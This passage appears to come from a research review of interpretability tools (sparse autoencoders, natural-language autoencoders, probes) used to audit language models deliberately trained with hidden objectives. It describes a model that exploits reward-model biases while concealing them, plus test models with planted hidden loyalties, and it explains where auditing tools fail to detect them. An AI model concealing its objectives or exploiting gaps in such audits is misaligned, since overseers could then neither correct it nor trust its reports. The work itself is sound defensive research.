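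### Why sparse autoencoders needed the invented documents

One of the interpretability tools was a sparse autoencoder (SAE). Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that agents could win with an SAE trained on the same data as the target model, but failed with one trained on a corpus that lacked the invented documents.

A likely explanation is that an SAE has a limited dictionary and is trained to reduce average error. If a concept matters on one token in a million, and leaving it out of the dictionary doubles the error on that token, the average error rises by only about 0.0001%. Using the entry for almost any common concept would reduce the average error more. Adding thousands of documents about reward model biases to the training data makes the concept common enough to be included.

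The invented documents also help with the label, because they would be among the texts on which this entry is most active. An auditor who opened the entry could read about the Oxford study there. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore suspect that the SAE may have worked mainly as a complicated way of searching the training data.

An SAE's dictionary can miss many features even when its reconstructions look good. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* tested four types of SAE on artificial data with known features. Three of them recovered only 7–9% of the features, although they explained about 71% of the variance. Features may be easier or harder to recover from real activations, but this result shows that a good reconstruction score is not enough to establish that a dictionary is complete.

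An SAE can also have a relevant feature that an auditor would be unlikely to recognise. For the Llama version, Sheshadri and colleagues used an SAE trained on ordinary conversations with the unmodified model. One feature was active on the invented documents, and also when the rebuilt model quoted a country's population, added unnecessary decimals, recommended a film or encouraged the user to vote. But on ordinary conversations with the original Llama, it responded mostly to chemistry and technology, and to some text about machine learning, so a label based on those conversations would hardly suggest a hidden objective. The researchers knew the objective when they examined the feature, and they did not test whether it would have helped an auditor who didn't.

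### An audit without the training data

In 2026, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues audited the original Haiku model again, this time with an NLA. They trained the NLA and a new SAE on general text without any of the invented documents.

The auditing agent was Claude Sonnet 4.6, chosen because it lacked knowledge of the original paper. It could always talk to the target model. Depending on the condition, it could also search training data, look up SAE features or read NLA descriptions. At the end, it had to report the root cause of the target model's misalignment and every quirk it had found.

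Claude Opus 4.6 graded the reports. A report won if it established that the target model had learned about its biases as a documented fact about reward models. It could do this by naming the Oxford study, finding training data that described the biases, or finding internal evidence that the model classified its own behaviour as a reward model bias. A report that listed every quirk but missed this cause would have lost.

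| Training data the agent could search | Agents with the SAE | Agents with the NLA |
|---|---|---|
| None | Won less than 3% of audits | Won 12–15% of audits |
| All of it | No reliable improvement | Improvement over agents without the NLA |
| Only the pretraining corpus, which held the invented documents | No reliable improvement | No improvement, because searching was enough |

The percentages in the first row come from Anthropic's summary of the work. In a typical win, the agent got the model to add chocolate to a recipe, then read NLA descriptions of the reply, some of which called the behaviour an example of known reward model biases. The SAE feature for chocolate in recipes correctly identified the quirk, but the agent could already see the chocolate in the recipe.

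Agents without the NLA almost never found the cause. Agents with it did substantially better, but still failed in about seven of eight audits. An auditor could run several audits. If each had an independent 12% chance of success, at least one of ten would succeed 72% of the time, but the auditor would have no grader who knew which of the ten reports was correct. If a report named reward models, the auditor could at least test it, for example by showing the model an article about a new preference and watching whether it complied.

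The 12–15% is not comparable to the 13% that Anthropic's single agent achieved in 2025, because the auditor model, the software around it and the grading rule were all different, and the earlier agent had access to training data.

#### When a search was enough

Agents that could search only the pretraining corpus did well without interpretability tools. They often searched for "reward model" and found the invented documents almost immediately. The researchers described the NLA as "almost a distraction".

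Agents did worse when they could also search the data from the second stage. They seem to have assumed that misalignment begins in fine-tuning, so they looked mainly there and missed the documents. The NLA helped in this condition because it could correct a wrong guess about where to look. It connected quirks that agents had already seen to the idea of a reward model bias, but did not significantly increase the number of quirks they found.

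#### The choice of layer

The NLA read a layer just before the middle of the model. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues chose this layer because earlier work on the same model had found a feature for reward model biases there. When they trained NLAs on a layer two-thirds of the way through, the descriptions often mentioned individual biases but not reward models.

For their other Claude NLAs, the researchers had used the layer two-thirds of the way through the model. If they had done the same here, the agents would probably have learned about chocolate but not its cause. Someone auditing an unfamiliar model has no earlier study to help them choose a layer. They could train NLAs on several layers, but this would take several times the compute.

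#### A rubric that credits internal evidence

The researchers adapted their grading rubric from the 2025 agent study. They thought the original gave too little credit to reports that established the model's knowledge through its internals instead of its training data, so they added a clause to cover such evidence. Two of them graded 22 reports by hand and adjusted the rubric until the grader's grades agreed with theirs. They then applied the rubric to every run without further changes.

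The change is reasonable, because an agent without training data can't cite any. But the new clause gives credit for the kind of evidence that an NLA supplies. It would also have credited an SAE feature for reward model bias, so the comparison isn't rigged, but the SAE had no such feature. Grading the same reports under the old rubric would show how much of the 12–15% depends on the new clause.

#### Whose knowledge the descriptions express

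The verbalizer began as a copy of the misaligned model, so its weights already contained what that model had learned from the invented documents. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge this and conclude that NLA training drew out the model's latent knowledge. As training progressed, the descriptions mentioned reward model biases more often, sometimes naming the Oxford study, even for general prompts such as "What is your hidden goal?" The mentions also spiked halfway through training, which the researchers could not explain.

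The PersonaQA problem also arises here. A description of the chocolate recipe may mention reward models because the activation represents them, or because the verbalizer has learned to associate them with misplaced chocolate. Training a copy of the model to describe vectors may also have weakened its tendency to conceal, so that it revealed what the original would have hidden. To separate these possibilities, one could give the same verbalizer activations from an ordinary Haiku 3.5 processing a recipe with chocolate. If the descriptions still mentioned reward models, that information would have to come from the verbalizer.

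The distinction matters less to the auditor than it did in the PersonaQA test. She wants to know what the model has learned, and output from a copy that describes the hidden objective is useful evidence of that. Explaining the recipe requires evidence that the model represented reward models while writing it, and the copy's output is weaker evidence of this.

### Readers and sparse autoencoders on other hidden behaviours

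The hidden-objective model is only one target, but *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) compared auditing tools on 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as loyalty to a particular country or opposition to AI regulation. An agent that could only chat with a model identified its behaviour in about 37% of runs. The most successful tools used a second language model to write varied prompts for the target, and raised the rate above 50%.

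Activation oracles were the best of the tools that read a model's internals, while SAEs helped less. On one group of models trained to oppose AI regulation, agents with an oracle succeeded 88% of the time and agents without one never did. The tests did not include NLAs.

SAEs did well in one case, where a different model opposed AI regulation. The features most active across 50 general prompts included "AI governance and oversight" and "regulatory frameworks". The agent followed this lead and confirmed it with further questions. Regulation is a common subject in ordinary text, so a general SAE has features for it. A belief about which flaws reward models share is much rarer, which may be why a similar SAE did not help with the Haiku model.

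An agent succeeded in AuditBench if any of up to ten guesses captured the hidden behaviour, the equivalent of the chocolate. It did not have to explain the cause. Even so, agents often failed to use good evidence. Some tools revealed the behaviour reliably when the researchers used them directly, but agents tried them only five to ten times before going back to chatting, or followed false leads. A low win rate for an agent with an SAE may therefore partly reflect how the agent used the SAE.

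### Sparse autoencoders as inputs to probes

If SAE features correspond to meaningful concepts, they might also be better inputs for a probe than raw activations. Only a few features are active at a time, so the probe might need fewer labelled examples and be less likely to pick up misleading cues.

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) tested this because earlier reports of success had mostly examined a single application, with comparison methods of uneven quality. SAE probes sometimes won on individual datasets, but adding them to a combination of other methods did not consistently improve results. SAEs also looked promising for finding misleading correlations and badly labelled data, until simpler methods gave similar results. *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing* reports that advantages for SAEs repeatedly disappeared once the researchers put real effort into the alternative.

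Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, interpretability researchers at Google DeepMind, chose a task on which SAEs should have had an advantage. They trained classifiers to detect harmful intent in user prompts and tested them out of distribution. SAEs did worse than ordinary linear probes. Partly because of this result, the team gave fundamental SAE research a lower priority in 2025.

One reason may be that an SAE discards information. A linear probe can use any direction in the activation, but an SAE probe can use only what the dictionary preserves, so more labels cannot recover any part of the signal that the dictionary leaves out.

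These studies test SAEs on properties that someone has already named and labelled, where probes are strongest, so they don't show that SAEs are useless for discovery. The 2026 audit tests discovery more directly. Its SAE found concepts that nobody had labelled for it, including chocolate in recipes, but failed to connect them. SAEs still have one advantage over NLAs. They apply a simple operation to the activation, so they presumably have less capacity to add information that isn't in it.

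### What a probe could have contributed

The agents in these audits had no linear probes to train. A probe for misplaced chocolate would have been easy to make but useless, because the chocolate is already visible in the recipe. A useful probe would need a label related to why the model added the chocolate.

An auditor who had already found several quirks could test whether they have a common factor without knowing what it is. She could train a probe to separate replies with chocolate or film recommendations from ordinary replies, then test it on replies with needless decimals. If the probe detected those too, the quirks would share a direction. This might work, because Sheshadri and colleagues found an SAE feature in the Llama version that was active on several unrelated quirks. But the shared direction could represent pleasing a reward model or just inserting something irrelevant, and the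 probe would give the same score either way.

The auditor can train a probe for the objective itself only if she already suspects that it involves reward models. Once an NLA description or a lucky prompt has suggested this, she could build contrasting examples, such as one text that attributes a preference to reward models and another that attributes the same preference to mathematicians. The examples would need varied wording, or the probe might learn only to recognise the phrase "reward model". If a good probe then scored high on the chocolate recipe, where the phrase doesn't occur, the score would support the NLA description, and a probe cannot make up an answer.

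An auditor could train a probe to detect deception without knowing the model's hidden objective. The probe might flag the model's claim that it merely finds a format helpful, and so reveal that the model was hiding something. But probes trained on instructed lies transfer poorly to other kinds of deception, and this model learned its concealment in training. *43 SAE features differentiate concealment from confession*, a small follow-up on the Llama version, found features that distinguish replies that hide the objective from replies that admit it. However, some of them reflected language patterns that the base model already had, and the signal vanished when the analysis averaged over whole conversations instead of the assistant's replies. The comparison also needed replies already sorted into concealments and confessions, and an auditor can't sort them without knowing the objective.
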